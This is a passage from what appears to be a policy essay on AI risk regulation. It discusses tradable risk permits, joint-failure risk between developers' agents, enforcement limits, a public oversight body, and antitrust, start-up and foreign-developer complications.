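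Auctions and trading can make a limit much cheaper to meet. Suppose two developers, A and B, each create 60 units of risk, and the limit is 100 in total. Removing a unit costs A $5 million and B $40 million. If each may create only 50 units, each must remove ten, at a combined cost of $450 million. If B can instead buy permits for ten units from A, A removes all 20 units for $100 million.

The combined risk from several developers isn't simply the sum of their individual risks. In the joint-failure case, A and B each create a 1% risk alone and C creates none, so together they would need permits for only 2%, even though the actual risk is 10%. The government could hold back permits for the other eight percentage points, but it would first have to know how the developers' systems interact.

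Trading can also change the total risk while the number of permits stays the same. Suppose each permit covers one agent, and the danger comes from meetings between A's agents and B's. If each developer has 50 agents, 2,500 pairs are possible. If A buys 40 of B's permits, A has 90 agents and B has 10, so only 900 pairs are possible. This reduces the danger from meetings, but a flaw in A's model would now affect 90 agents instead of 50.

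Enforcement would be difficult as well. A developer with 25 permits would be allowed to cause a catastrophe once in 4,000 years on average, and no test can confirm a rate that low. Saeri and colleagues also observe that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Their experts put 18 of the 24 risks above that level if companies and governments take no further AI-specific precautions. If those estimates are roughly right, a strict limit would leave no permits to distribute until the industry became much safer.

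Limits on countable quantities are more realistic. If a payment network can safely handle a million requests a second, its operator can divide that capacity among developers and cut off agents that exceed their allowance. Equal, size-based and auctioned shares all make sense here. A regulator could also limit the speed of a race between developers, for example by requiring at least six weeks of safety testing before every release. A minimum that applies to everyone removes the temptation to cut testing to two weeks, and the regulator doesn't have to divide anything among developers.

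### A public body that watches the total

Each of these limits requires someone to look at the whole industry. A public body could collect confidential reports from every developer, test different companies' agents together, look for shared components and set common limits. Ramakrishnan argues more broadly for such oversight, on the grounds that liability after the event is inadequate for frontier AI and in some respects perverse. He wants government institutions or credibly neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce risks beforehand.

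The most common objection is that governments lack the competence. Friedman points out that AI companies have more expertise and resources than regulators, and that rules may be out of date before they take effect, so he would leave the choice of precautions to the companies. But a developer's expertise is mostly in its own models. To test A's agents with B's, a regulator mainly needs access to both, which neither developer can demand from the other. The objection is stronger for models that a company uses only internally, because officials would depend on its staff to explain what the models could do.

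Agreements between rivals to release fewer models or test them for longer may also raise antitrust problems, because customers could have less choice and pay more. Friedman thinks that sincere cooperation on safety would probably be legal under American antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. If a public body sets the rules, companies have less need to negotiate with each other. Its rules could still protect the leading companies from competition, particularly if it allocates permits by size.

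Rules that look fair could still hurt small firms. In the example with $400 billion of unpaid damages, a start-up with 1% of the risk score would owe $4 billion. Investors might refuse to fund a company that a competitor's mistake could bankrupt. Exempting small companies would solve this, but a small company can train a dangerous model if methods become efficient enough. A better compromise would be to charge start-ups a modest fee in advance and still require them to pass the same safety tests as large firms.

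Foreign developers are the hardest to include. A government can make foreign companies join a fund or accept inspections as a condition of selling in its market, but this doesn't work on a company that publishes its model for anyone to download and has no assets in the country. Foreign developers can also undermine the limit on total risk. Suppose domestic developers together create 60 units of risk, foreign developers create another 60, and a government wants the total to be no more than 100. It can make its own companies cut their risk to 40. But if their customers then switch to foreign models and the risk from those rises to 80, the total is still 120.
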